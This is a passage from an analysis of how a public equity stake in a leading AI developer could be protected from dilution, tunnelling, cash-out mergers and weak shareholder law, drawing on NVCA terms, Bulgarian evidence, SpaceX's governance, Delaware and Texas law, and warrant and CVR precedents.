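*A* is the number of shares before the issue, *C* is the number of new shares, and *B* is the number the company would have issued for the same money at the old conversion price. In the insider sale, *A* is 1,250 million and *C* is 250 million. *B* is 31.25 million, because the company raised $25 billion and the old conversion price was $800. The new conversion price is about $683, so the public's preferred shares convert into 58.5 million common shares. *Venture Capital 2025* (Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the "broad-based" version, which also counts shares reserved for outstanding options, as standard in the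 United States.

Both formulas have a serious gap when the company succeeds, because they compare the new price with the old conversion price, not with what the shares are worth. Suppose the developer becomes dominant, its 1,250 million shares are worth $8,000 each, and it sells insiders another 1,250 million at $800. The public's stake would fall from $400 billion to $220 billion, but neither formula would give it any extra shares, because $800 is not below the conversion price. Investors designed these terms for companies whose value had fallen, but the case that matters most here is a company that has become far more valuable.

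NVCA's model charter also exempts many kinds of share issue from the formula, including stock for staff and, in optional clauses, stock for lenders, suppliers and the owners of acquired companies. When the company issues shares for property instead of cash, its board decides in good faith what the property is worth. A controlling owner who had chosen the board could use either provision to dilute the public stake, though a court might later find that the directors had not acted in good faith.

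### A fixed percentage

The simplest protection is a top-up that keeps the public at a fixed fraction *f* of the company. Whenever the company issues *n* shares to others, it must also give the public *t* free shares, where

*t* = (*f* × (*N* + *n*) − *s*)/(1 − *f*)

For the first sale of 250 million shares, the top-up is about 13.2 million shares, which leaves the public with 63.2 million of 1,263.2 million shares, or 5%. The top-up requires no cash and no judgment about whether the price is fair. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill on public ownership of AI companies would write a top-up into law.

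The agreement must define the 5% carefully. If it means 5% of the common shares, the company can issue preferred shares that rank ahead of them. If it covers only the parent company, a subsidiary can own the best models and sell its own shares to insiders. A sound top-up would count every class of share, every security that can convert into shares, and the shares of subsidiaries. It would also need to prevent large liquidation preferences, since a holder of 5% of all the shares can still be paid last if the company is sold or liquidated.

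The usual objection to a stake that can't be diluted is correct: it makes raising money more expensive for the company. When the company raises $200 billion at a fair price, the public's 5% rises from $40 billion to $50 billion, although the public has paid nothing. New investors ask for more shares to avoid bearing that cost, so the existing private owners lose $10 billion.

Suppose the $200 billion is for a data centre that would add $205 billion to the company's value. The existing owners would gain from the project without the top-up, but with it the private owners should refuse, because they would lose money unless the data centre were worth at least $200 billion/0.95, or about $210.5 billion. The public would also lose from that refusal. This seems tolerable for a 5% stake, but if the public had a fixed 20%, the project would have to be worth $250 billion. The company could avoid the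 problem by borrowing or by using its own profits, though a young developer may not be able to borrow or earn enough.

A good compromise would be for the top-up to compensate the public only for shares sold below their fair value while the developer still depends on outside investors. A sale at fair value would then cost the company nothing extra. In the insider sale, about 8.9 million free shares would bring the public's stake back to $40 billion. Once the developer had gone several years without needing outside capital, the public's percentage would become fixed. The objection would be much weaker by then, because a company that can pay for its own expansion has few honest reasons to issue large numbers of shares. An independent party would still have to judge fair value in the early years. The parties should write the date or test for the switch into the original agreement, before the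 developer is powerful enough to refuse.

### Who can waive the protection

Who can waive the pre-emptive right matters more than its formula. Under NVCA's model agreement, the company and the holders of a majority of the major investors' shares can together waive the right for all investors. If the public holds 50 million of the major investors' 600 million shares, the others can outvote it. The waiver can be retroactive, and it binds investors who did not agree to it or know about it. Investors who vote for a waiver can still buy new shares themselves, although an optional clause would give the others a chance to buy in proportion.

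Under the same agreement, a provision that names a particular investor can be waived only with that investor's consent. A public fund should therefore have a clause that names it, rather than rely on one that covers the major investors as a group.

NVCA's model charter allows either a specified group of preferred shareholders or a majority of the affected series to waive an adjustment under the price formulas. If the public were the only holder of its own series and the charter required that series' consent, no one else could waive the adjustment. But a majority might still be able to convert all the preferred shares into common ones, which would remove the protection, so the public would need a veto over conversion too. In *Greenmont Capital Partners v. Mary's Gone Crackers* (2012), a Delaware investor could veto changes to its series but had no separate veto over conversion. It argued that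 its veto prevented the majority from converting its shares, and lost.

If the top-up is in a contract between the company and a public fund, both must agree to any change. If it is in the charter, the board and shareholders with a majority of the votes can generally amend it, though Delaware law usually gives a class of shares its own vote on changes that harm its special rights. The charter should also cover mergers, including cash-out mergers, which can end both the shares and the top-up. If the top-up is in a statute, only a legislature can amend it.

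The limit on authorised shares is a weaker protection. Ganor (2014) argues that managers can issue stock to get around shareholders, and that this limit caps their power to do so. But shareholders can vote to raise the limit, and a controlling owner may have enough votes to do it alone.

Later investors often have legitimate reasons to ask for waivers. An investor who wants 10% of a company may find that existing holders have first claim on the shares. With a top-up, part of the investor's money in effect goes to the public. NVCA notes that companies and investors often negotiate who gets new shares and waive the formal right, but that having the right strengthens a holder's bargaining position. It would strengthen the public's position only if the public's representatives could refuse to waive it. Even then, they would probably have to give something up if the developer would run out of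 money without the new investment.

### Why the protection usually ends at a listing

Most of these rights end before the company becomes a large public one. Under NVCA's model agreement, the pre-emptive right ends immediately before the company's initial public offering. Under NVCA's model charter, a large enough offering converts all preferred shares into common shares, which ends the price formulas and the liquidation preferences. Nixon Peabody, a US law firm, describes investors' contractual rights as transitional tools for the period before their shares can trade publicly.

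There are sensible reasons for this. Stock-market investors want to buy one ordinary class of share without studying a private contract that might give somebody else free stock. A listed company may need to raise money in days, and offering the new shares to early investors first would slow it down. Early investors also need the protection less, since they can sell their shares or buy more, and a market price makes it easier to spot when new shares are sold very cheaply. US exchange rules generally require a shareholder vote before a listed company privately sells 20% or more of its shares below the market price, but a controlling owner can win that vote alone.

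These reasons apply less to a public stake, whose holder is supposed to keep it for decades. Founders often keep shares with ten votes each after a listing, and investors still buy into their companies despite these special rights. A public top-up could also survive a listing if the prospectus disclosed it. If the agreement copies the standard venture terms, the public will probably lose its protection years before the developer becomes dominant.

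### What happened in Bulgaria

Bulgaria strengthened its rules on share issues in 2002, four years after a mass privatisation put 1,040 companies on its stock exchange. Atanasov and colleagues used the change to study the rules' effects. They followed share ownership, delistings and accounts from 1998 to 2003, and compared companies at high and low risk of tunnelling, the transfer of value to a controlling owner at the other shareholders' expense.

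Small shareholders already had pre-emptive rights before 2002, but the notice periods were short, the authorities often failed to enforce the rules and nobody could trade the rights. When companies made large issues, outside shareholders on average bought almost none of the new stock. In 109 of 128 such issues the number of shares more than doubled. Sofarma, one of the most actively traded companies, announced new shares at 1 lev when its existing shares traded at about 13 lev, and increased its share count by 536%. If the market price was right, each existing share would have fallen to about 2.9 lev, and a holder who bought no new shares would have lost more than three-quarters of the value of their stake.

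Controlling owners also forced small shareholders out. Of the 822 companies with usable records, 492 left the stock exchange, and 386 of those did so without any formal offer for the small shareholders' shares. In the other delistings, the owner had to pay at least the average market price of the previous three months, but could lower that price beforehand through a dilutive share issue or trades between related parties at low prices. Atanasov, Ciccotello and Gyoshev (2005), in an earlier paper also called *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, estimated that shareholders received about 25% of what their shares were worth in forced buyouts.

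The 2002 law required listed companies to give every shareholder tradable rights when they issued new stock. It also required both the regulator and a majority of outside shareholders to approve the price of a buyout. After that, outside shareholders on average took up their full portion of new issues. Dilution continued much as before in 79 companies that the law did not cover because they had already left the exchange. This makes it more likely that the law, rather than a general change in the economy, caused the improvement. The median buyout offer rose to 42% above the recent market price. This is based on only 31 offers, ten of them from before the change, but the difference is large.

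Share values rose most at companies where tunnelling had been most likely. Atanasov and colleagues measured this with Tobin's *q*, which is roughly the market value of a company's shares and debts divided by the book value of its assets. The average *q* before the reform was only 0.51. The reform raised *q* by about 0.10 more for a company whose estimated risk of dilution was one standard deviation higher.

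This is good evidence that tradable rights and price rules can protect small shareholders. But a new government had made better capital markets a priority and given the regulator more power, which the regulator used to make many owners raise their offers. A dominant AI developer might be able to prevent such enforcement.

Reported profits at the same high-risk companies fell, as a share of assets, by about five percentage points for each standard deviation of risk. Atanasov and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but they think the owners took more cash out of the companies because they could no longer issue themselves cheap shares. Share prices suggest that outsiders were still better off overall.

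## How can a controlling owner take the value without issuing new shares?

Like the owners in Bulgaria, the controlling owner of an AI developer could take value out of it without issuing himself cheap shares. Most ways of doing this leave the public's percentage unchanged, so a top-up would not prevent them.

### How share classes separate votes from profits

If a fraction *e* of a company's shares carry *k* votes each and the rest carry one, the *k*-vote shares have this fraction of the votes:

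votes = *k* × *e*/(*k* × *e* + 1 − *e*)

Suppose the controlling owner of the example company holds 100 million of its 1,000 million shares, and each of his shares has ten votes while the others have one. He has 1,000 million votes and everyone else has 900 million, so he has about 53% of the votes but would receive only 10% of any dividend. An owner with ten-vote shares needs just over one-eleventh of the equity, or about 9.1%, to hold a majority of the votes.

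This gap affects how much he gains by diverting money from the company. If the company pays a dividend of $1 billion, he gets $100 million. If he diverts the $1 billion to a business he alone owns, he gets all of it. Even if taxes and lawyers took half the money, he would have $500 million instead of $100 million. An owner with 45% of the shares has less to gain, but he still profits from any scheme that lets him keep more than 45 cents of each dollar diverted.

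Musk has 82% of the votes at SpaceX, but he could sell most of his shares and still control the board. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its listing, holders of the ten-vote Class B shares separately elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it. Other people held about 477 million Class B shares, so Musk could outvote them in that election by keeping slightly more than that, or about 3.7% of the company. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an American association of large investors, objected to this rule in a letter to the company.

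Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk calling this "not common", because boards can usually dismiss a chief executive. The charter also takes away most of the separate votes that Texas law would otherwise give each class of shares, including a class's vote on exchanging or cancelling its shares.

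### Never paying a dividend

A controlling owner who withholds dividends goes without them too, but he can manage without them more easily than the public can, because he can pay himself a salary or borrow against his shares.

The public loses more when investors stop expecting to receive the cash. Suppose the example company accumulates $200 billion and investors think the owner will waste or divert 40% of it. They will value that cash at $120 billion, so the public's 5% of it is worth $6 billion instead of $10 billion, even before the owner takes anything.

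Not much prevents a controlling owner from withholding dividends, since courts rarely order a company to pay them. SpaceX has never paid a cash dividend and doesn't expect to in the foreseeable future, which is normal for a company still investing heavily. A charter could require the company to pay out a quarter of its profits once it no longer needed outside capital, but the owner would still have a lot of influence over how much profit the company reported.

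### Moving models, chips and contracts to an affiliate

*Tunneling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) uses the term for both outright theft by a controlling shareholder and transactions that courts accept. In one French case it discusses, the family that controlled a company set up a second one, which built a warehouse and rented it to the first. A minority shareholder sued and lost.

An AI developer could rent chips in the same way. If the example company pays its owner's affiliate $30 billion a year for computing worth $20 billion, the public bears $500 million of the overcharge each year. Licensing the company's best model to the affiliate for a token fee could be much worse. If that moved $600 billion of the company's value to the affiliate, an owner with 10% of the shares would lose $60 billion on them and gain $600 billion through the affiliate. The public would also find it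 harder to prove that the fee was unfair, because a unique model has no market price that a court can look up, as computing does.

In *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan tried to measure tunnelling in Indian business groups, where the controlling family often owns much of some companies and little of others. They looked at what happened when a whole industry did well. If families were tunnelling, some of the extra profit should have disappeared from companies they owned little of and turned up in those they owned more of.

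They found that, for the same improvement in an industry, profits rose by roughly a quarter to a third less at group companies than at independent ones. Companies in which the family had a large stake also gained when the industries of companies in which it had a small stake did well. Much of the transfer seemed to happen through items outside ordinary operations, which might include interest or one-off gains. Siegel and Choudhury (2012) later argued that group companies compete differently from independent ones, and that the evidence of tunnelling disappears after accounting for this. The amount of tunnelling in India is therefore disputed.

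SpaceX already does a lot of business with its insiders' companies. Its AI subsidiary, xAI, has agreed to pay about $20.2 billion over the life of three leases for computing equipment from Valor, the investment firm of one of SpaceX's directors. xAI also bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. These deals may be fair, and SpaceX says its own commercial agreements with Tesla are on terms at least as good as outsiders would offer. But an owner who wanted to divert value could use the same kinds of deals to do it.

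SpaceX's audit committee is supposed to review insider deals above $120,000, except for some that its policy approves in advance. But the charter allows Musk to compete with SpaceX and to take many business opportunities elsewhere, unless they came to him "expressly and solely" in his role at the company. If he thought of a valuable new AI product, he could probably develop it in his own business.

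### Selective buybacks

A company can also overpay for its owner's shares. Suppose the example company buys 5 million shares from him for $4,000 each, when they are worth $800. The company spends $20 billion, which leaves it worth $780 billion. The public's percentage rises from 5% to 5.03%, but the value of its stake falls from $40 billion to $39.2 billion. The owner keeps about 51% of the votes.

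American rules generally require a formal tender offer to be open to every holder of the class at the same price, but a company can negotiate a private purchase from one shareholder. Directors who approved the purchase above might be sued for breaching their duties. A contractual right to sell the same fraction of its own shares on the same terms would protect the public better. The buyback would then be much less attractive to the owner, because the company would have to overpay everyone with that right.

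### A cash-out merger before a breakthrough

In a cash-out merger, the minority holders must give up their shares for money. The owner can set up a new company, have the developer merge with it and use his votes to approve the deal. Each public share then becomes a right to a fixed sum.

Suppose the owner of the example company does this at $800 a share, so the public receives $40 billion. Five years later the company is worth $8,000 billion, ten times as much. The public's 5% would have been worth $400 billion, so the public has lost $360 billion of gains. If the public had invested the $40 billion at 7% a year, it would have about $56 billion, and the loss would be about $344 billion.

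The $40 billion may still have been a fair price if nobody had good reason to expect such growth when the merger took place. But the public wanted the shares partly as insurance against losing wages to AI, and a fair price doesn't replace that insurance. It would be like an insurer cancelling a fire policy and refunding its fair value a year before the house burned down. A public stake therefore needs a veto over cash-out mergers as well as a right to a fair price.

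### What a court counts as fair value

Appraisal is a shareholder's right to have a court decide what her shares were worth, instead of accepting the merger price. In Delaware she must demand it before the shareholders vote, must not vote for the merger, and must keep her shares until the merger takes effect. The court values the whole company as a continuing business and awards her a proportionate part of that value. It doesn't apply a discount for her lack of control, and it excludes any value that comes from the merger itself.

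Under the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the court can count future prospects that were known or could have been proved at the date of the merger, and excludes only speculative value. Suppose that when the controlling owner bought out the public for $40 billion, the example company's managers had an unannounced model that made the company worth $2,000 billion. The court should award the public $100 billion. It would not award the full $400 billion if the rest of the growth came from later discoveries.

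If the owner expects a large training run to succeed, he can exploit this rule by scheduling the run for the month after the merger. A court would then have to value his expectation, which is much harder than valuing a finished model. *Cede & Co. v. Technicolor* (1996) would help the public somewhat. In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court held that fair value included a new controlling owner's business plans if he had started to carry them out before the merger.

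Appraisal is also much more useful to a large holder. Delaware courts generally dismiss a claim over listed shares unless the claimants together hold more than 1% of the class or more than $1 million of stock at the merger price. A public fund with $40 billion could easily meet that test, but a child with one $800 share would need more than a thousand other people to demand appraisal in time.

### What remains of Delaware's protection

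Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has traditionally been strict about deals between a company and its controlling owner. If a shareholder sued over such a deal, the owner often had to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

Courts have sometimes made owners pay heavily under this test. In *Americas Mining v. Theriault* (2012), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an award of about $2 billion, including interest, against a group that had made its listed subsidiary overpay for a mining company. In the Dole Food case (2015), the controlling owner bought out the other shareholders at $13.50 a share. The judge found that Dole's president had given the independent directors falsely low forecasts. He awarded the shareholders another $2.74 a share, or about $148 million. An AI developer's insiders could mislead directors about a new model in much the same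 way.

A 2025 law, Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), made these suits harder to win. Most deals with a controlling owner now need approval only from a committee of disinterested directors or by a majority vote of the disinterested shareholders. Cash-out mergers need both. If the company gives the people approving the deal the important facts and meets the law's other conditions, the owner is safe from damages and from a court order undoing the deal (Skadden, 2026).

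The change matters especially when the company licenses a model to an affiliate, because the public may get no vote. The owner can't put his own employees on the committee, but he can elect directors who admire him and know he could replace them. In the mining case, a committee of independent directors had approved the purchase, and the court still found it unfair. Under SB 21, a court might not consider the price at all. The Dole shareholders would have a better chance today than those in the mining case, since directors who have received false forecasts can't give informed approval.

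A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged SB 21 after the company bought assets from its controlling owner for $117 million. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in February 2026 (Klehr Harrison, 2026). According to Mondaq, the law also covers deals made before it passed, unless someone had sued by 17 February 2025. A public holder therefore can't rely on keeping the protection that existed when it received its shares.

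### Moving to a friendlier state

A company can change the state whose law governs its internal affairs if its board and shareholders approve, and a controlling owner can usually win the shareholder vote. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court said judges should generally defer to the board's decision to move, even if the move reduces the owner's exposure to future lawsuits.

Tesla moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package. Delaware's supreme court later restored the package. SpaceX also moved to Texas in 2024, according to Particle News. A move can affect both which law applies and where shareholders sue. *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State* (Corso, 2026) reports that a Delaware judge sent three suits against Tesla and Musk to Texas, and that the investors appealed.

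Delaware passed SB 21 amid concern that companies would leave, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended it for the state. Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law* reports that Texas lawmakers want their state to become the "corporate law capital of America". States that compete for companies have a reason to please whoever decides where to incorporate, which at a controlled company is the controlling owner.

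Texas's Senate Bill 29 (SB 29), passed in 2025, lets a listed company block derivative suits by anyone with less than a set percentage of its shares, up to 3%. Shareholders bring derivative suits on the company's behalf, and these suits are the usual way to challenge tunnelling because the company itself has lost the money. Southwest Airlines adopted the 3% threshold two days after the governor signed the law, according to DLA Piper (2026). Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) describes the first major test, in which a federal judge dismissed a claim by a man who owned 100 of Southwest's roughly 491 million shares.

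A reasonable argument for a limit is that someone with 100 shares has little of his own money at stake, and his lawyers may sue mainly to collect fees. But a 3% limit also stops people with good claims. In the example company, a public fund with 5% could sue, while 50 million citizens with one share each could sue only if 30 million of them acted together.

Texas law also makes a lawsuit hard to win. It presumes that directors and officers of a listed company acted in good faith and in the company's interest. A claimant must rebut that presumption and prove a breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Showing that Musk's company overpaid one of his other businesses would probably not be enough.

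### SpaceX's limits on lawsuits

SpaceX has adopted the 3% limit. At its offering price, 3% of the company was worth about $53 billion. Even if all of the roughly 73 million American children received a share from SpaceX and a matching one from Musk, together they would own only about 1.1% of the company. SpaceX also requires shareholders to hold 3% to put most proposals to a vote, and to solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

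SpaceX shareholders must bring most disputes to the Texas Business Court, without a jury. The company's bylaws also ban class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many with the same complaint. The ban matters most for claims that shareholders bring for themselves, such as that a merger price was unfair, because few people would hire a lawyer over one underpriced share.

If a court refuses to send a case to the Business Court and no further appeal is possible, the bylaws require private arbitration in Houston. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made this easier in September 2025, when it said a mandatory arbitration clause would no longer affect its decision to let a share offering go ahead, though it did not decide that every such clause was enforceable. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes SpaceX as the first major company to list under the new policy. Bloomberg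 Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) argues that the company's arbitration rules largely recreate an ordinary securities case without the class action.

Courts might refuse to enforce some of these limits, as SpaceX itself warns investors. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains that federal law strongly supports class-action bans in arbitration agreements but may not give the same support to SpaceX's ban on class actions in court. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect a challenge and think the company could also face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

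### The proposed merger of SpaceX and Tesla

A merger between SpaceX and Tesla would put Musk on both sides of a deal worth about $3.5 trillion. He owns nearly a fifth of Tesla and just under half of SpaceX, according to The Korea Times' *Musk's public endorsement of SpaceX-Tesla deal may throw a wrench in talks* (2026). If the terms moved $100 billion of value from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, he would lose about $20 billion on his Tesla shares and gain about $45 billion on his SpaceX shares. SpaceX's small shareholders would gain too. An owner's conflict of interest can therefore benefit minority shareholders in the company he owns a larger percentage of, at the expense of those in the other.

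Tesla and SpaceX have each formed a special committee of independent directors, and Musk says he can't take part in their discussions. But IBTimes Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger* points out that one director, Ira Ehrenpreis, sits on both boards. Neither company had named its committee's members. Pritchard (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the companies could agree on an all-stock deal by the end of the year.

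Musk says Tesla would need approval from half of all its shares. IBTimes UK's *Musk Says Tesla and SpaceX Have Merger Committees* notes that this is different from approval by a majority of shareholders independent of him. If his 20% counts, he needs only another 30%, less than two-fifths of the shares he doesn't own.

Shareholders who objected to a SpaceX-Tesla merger could do little, according to legal experts cited in The Business Times' *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). Tesla shareholders sued for years over the company's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, in which Musk also owned a large stake. Directors settled for $60 million, but the Delaware courts upheld the deal. The law professor Eric Talley told The Korea Times that a challenge in Texas would be harder to predict.

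### The case for founder control

A controlling founder can protect a company's mission from its investors. If he wants to delay a dangerous model or give shares to the public, ordinary shareholders can't replace the board to stop him. A developer whose shares each carry one vote might abandon such a plan after a bad year or a hostile takeover bid. A company can also use special shares to give this power to a trust, as Anthropic does.

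Founder control may also benefit investors, at least at first. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that investors initially valued American companies with unequal voting rights more highly than similar companies with one class of shares, but that this advantage faded over the years. This supports giving founders extra votes that expire. But SpaceX's Class B shares keep their extra votes until the holder transfers the shares outside a permitted group that includes relatives and certain trusts.

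A founder can protect the company's mission without having sole power to approve its deals with his own businesses. A charter could let him elect the board and decide when to release a model, but require a majority of the other shareholders to approve any large contract with his businesses. It could also give the public a separate veto over any cash-out. These approvals would cause some delay and might occasionally block a good deal, but those drawbacks seem small for a founder who doesn't intend to take value from the other shareholders.

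## What do warrants, contingent value rights and escrowed shares add?

A developer that refuses to give the public 5% of its shares today may still agree to hand over something if the company becomes enormously valuable. It can commit to this with a warrant, a contingent value right (CVR) or shares in escrow. Like a promise of profits, these cost the current owners little unless the company succeeds. But each usually depends on a condition, and the developer can often influence whether that condition is met.

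| | Warrant | CVR | Escrowed shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the public holds on day one | A contract to buy shares later | A contract for a fixed payment | A conditional right to shares that already exist |
| What triggers the transfer | The condition comes true and the holder pays the strike price | A named event happens by a deadline | The agent receives the proof or instructions that the agreement requires |
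| Who can influence the trigger | The company, through its share price, structure and timing | The company, if the event concerns its own products or profits | The people who sign instructions or certify the condition |
| If someone buys the company first | A warrant that hasn't vested may end with nothing | The buyer normally takes over the obligation | The agent holds the sale money instead, if the agreement says so |

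### How a warrant works

The strike price of a warrant is what the holder pays the company for each share, and the expiry date is the last day the holder can buy at that price. If the strike price is $800 and the shares trade at $1,000, the holder gains $200 a share by exercising the warrant. If the shares trade at $700, the holder has no reason to exercise it, though someone who expects the price to rise might still buy the warrant.

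A warrant holder isn't yet a shareholder, so she has no votes and receives no dividends. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Simons v. Cogan* (1988) that directors owe no fiduciary duties to holders of debt convertible into shares, and Delaware courts treat warrant holders similarly. Nearly all of her protection therefore has to come from the contract. Its adjustment clauses change the strike price, the number of shares and any other condition when the company reorganises its shares.

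Suppose the example company, with 1 billion shares at $800 each, gives a public fund a warrant to buy 20 million new shares at one cent each. The fund can exercise the warrant only if the share price exceeds $8,000 after 15 years. The warrant OpenAI gave its nonprofit in 2025 has a similar condition.

For the warrant to pay out, the share price would have to grow by about 16.6% a year for 15 years. If the chance of that is 5% and the fund's 20 million shares would then be worth $160 billion, the fund would receive $8 billion on average at the end of the 15 years. Giving it the shares today would cost the other owners about $16 billion now. The warrant costs them less because the public gets nothing in the other 95% of cases, including those where the company still becomes several times as valuable.

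### The step at $8,000

The fund gets shares worth about $160 billion if the share price is $8,010 on the test date, but nothing if it is $7,990.

This gives the other shareholders a strong reason to keep the price just below the threshold. If the company is worth $8,010 billion and the warrant vests, they will own 1,000 million of 1,020 million shares, worth about $7,853 billion. If the company is worth $7,990 billion, the warrant does not vest and they keep all of it, so they are about $137 billion better off even though the company is worth $20 billion less.

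They can get this result without reducing the company's value. If the board pays a special dividend of $20 a share just before the test, the price should fall from $8,010 to about $7,990, and the shareholders will have the $20 billion in cash. The company could also delay announcing a new model until the week after the test.

A better warrant would vest gradually. Suppose the number of shares rose evenly from zero at a price of $4,000 to 20 million at $8,000. If someone pushed the price down by $20, from $8,010 to $7,990, the fund would get 19.95 million shares instead of 20 million. It would lose 50,000 shares, worth about $400 million, so manipulating the price would be much less tempting. Using the average price over several months and adding back special dividends would make the test even harder to manipulate.

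### Splits, spin-offs and mergers

In a ten-for-one share split, each old share becomes ten new ones worth a tenth as much. Suppose the example company is worth $12 trillion after 15 years. Without a split, each share would be worth $12,000, well above the $8,000 the warrant requires. After a split, there would be 10 billion shares worth $1,200 each, so the warrant wouldn't vest. The company would have to be worth $80 trillion for the new shares to reach $8,000.

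The right adjustment for a ten-for-one split is to divide the threshold and the strike price by ten and multiply the number of shares by ten. Professionally drafted warrants nearly always cover splits, but lawyers have to check that the clause also changes the threshold. Ordinary warrants have a strike price but no vesting threshold, so a clause copied from one could leave the $8,000 threshold unchanged.

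A spin-off can also stop the warrant from vesting. Suppose the company moves its best models into a new company and gives its shareholders one share in the new company for each share they own. The new shares trade at $9,000 and the old ones fall to $3,000. Shareholders still have $12,000 for each original share, but the fund's warrant on the old company doesn't vest. The price test should therefore include the value of everything the company has distributed to shareholders, and the fund should receive the same distributions when it exercises the warrant.

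If a merger happens before the share price reaches the threshold, the price can no longer reach it. Suppose the controlling owner buys out the other shareholders for $5,000 a share in year 10. Many warrants give the holder what it would have received by exercising just before the merger, but the fund couldn't have exercised a warrant that hadn't vested. It might get nothing, even though the price needed to grow by only about 9.9% a year from $5,000 to reach $8,000 on time.

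The contract could make the whole warrant vest when someone buys the company, so the fund would receive $100 billion. That may be too generous, since the share price might never have reached $8,000. Under the gradual schedule, a merger at $5,000 a share would release 5 million shares, worth $25 billion. Alternatively, the company could pay the warrant's value as calculated by an option-pricing formula, which accounts for the time left and how much the share price varies. The company's owner would then have a reason to argue for assumptions that lower that value, so an independent valuer should choose them.

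The number of shares also needs protection against dilution. The simplest way would be to define the warrant as a percentage of the company on the day of exercise, using the same broad definition that a top-up needs.

### When the company refuses to honour a warrant

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, refused to let investors exercise their warrants in 2022, soon after it went public by merging with a listed shell company. According to the trial court's opinion on FindLaw, both sides agreed that investors could exercise the warrants 30 days after the merger if the registration statement for the shares was effective and the prospectus was current. Companies file these documents and keep them up to date when they offer shares to the public. The investors thought Getty had met both conditions, but Getty said it hadn't, as Judge Chin explains in the appeal opinion.

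In January 2026, the appeal court ruled two to one for three investment funds and affirmed an award of nearly $88 million, Bloomberg Law reports. One of the funds had bought another 11.6 million warrants after Getty first turned it away, and it won nothing for those, according to Boardroom Alpha. *Getty Wants 2nd Circ. To Rehear $100M Investor Dispute* (Corso, 2026) reports that Getty then asked for a rehearing.

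The funds had a good contract and an ordinary corporate opponent, but they still needed more than three years to win. The dispute was about the paperwork for registering the shares, which Getty controlled. A public fund should have the right to receive unregistered shares if the company hasn't done that paperwork, and to make the company register them afterwards.

### What the US government got for its warrants

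Chrysler gave the US government warrants in 1980 in return for guaranteeing its loans. The warrants let the government buy 14.4 million shares until 1990 at $13 each, well above the market price when it received them. Chrysler recovered and repaid the loans in 1983, seven years early. It then asked the government to part with the warrants cheaply. The government auctioned them instead, and Chrysler bought them back for about $311 million, or $21.60 per warrant.

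By then, Chrysler no longer needed the government's help and would have preferred to keep the gain. The government did well partly because it held warrants that other investors could buy, so it didn't have to accept Chrysler's own estimate of their value.

Congress also required the Treasury to take warrants from the banks it rescued in 2008. For listed banks, the warrants covered a number of shares equal to 15% of the Treasury's investment divided by the strike price, which was a recent average of the bank's share price. The Treasury invested $25 billion in JPMorgan Chase and got ten-year warrants to buy about 88 million shares at $42.42 each.

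A bank that had repaid the Treasury could buy back its warrants at fair market value. The bank made an offer, and the Treasury compared it with market quotations, an option-pricing model and estimates from outside asset managers. If the two couldn't agree, either side could call for independent appraisers. If the bank didn't buy, the Treasury could sell the warrants to investors. Goldman Sachs paid $1.1 billion for its warrants in July 2009. JPMorgan and the Treasury disagreed about the price, so the Treasury auctioned that bank's warrants in December 2009 for about $950 million.

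The Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the rescue, estimated in July 2009 that the first 11 banks to buy back their warrants had paid only 66% of the warrants' value. Most of these banks were small, so the amounts were too. The Treasury eventually collected roughly $8 billion from bank warrants in the main programme. In 2010 the rescue's inspector general criticised the Treasury for keeping poor records of its negotiations and telling some banks more than others about the price it wanted.

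Even if the public sells its warrants at a fair price, it gives up any share of later growth. When JPMorgan's warrants expired in October 2018, its shares were trading above $100, so warrants for 88 million shares would have been worth more than $5 billion. The Treasury had good reasons to sell in 2009, since it wanted to get out of the banks and couldn't know how strongly they would recover. But a public fund that holds a warrant as protection against an AI developer's success loses that protection if it sells early. The US government has also taken warrants from the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and from the chipmaker Intel.

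### What a CVR pays for

Companies mostly use CVRs in takeovers, when the buyer and the seller disagree about how likely a new drug is to succeed. The buyer pays less at first and promises an extra sum if the drug does well. Gibson Dunn's *Contingent Value Rights* (2026) found them in 19 of 116 takeovers of listed biopharma companies worth $1 billion to $25 billion between 2015 and mid-2026. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the buyer normally appoints a rights agent, who manages the CVRs, helps with payments and sometimes acts for the holders.

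An AI developer could use a contingent value right (CVR) to promise the public $40 billion if its annual profit exceeds $300 billion by the end of 2035. The public wouldn't need to worry about dilution or wait for a dividend. But like any fixed debt, a CVR protects the public poorly if the company is extremely successful, unless the payment grows with the company.

### Bristol-Myers Squibb and Celgene

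The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb bought its competitor Celgene in 2019. For each Celgene share it paid $50, one of its own shares and one contingent value right (CVR). In its *Contingent Value Rights Agreement* (2019), Bristol-Myers Squibb promised $9 per CVR if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three Celgene drugs on time, and nothing if any of them missed its deadline. The deadline was 31 December 2020 for ozanimod, a multiple sclerosis drug, and for liso-cel, a lymphoma treatment. It was 31 March 2021 for ide-cel, a multiple myeloma treatment.

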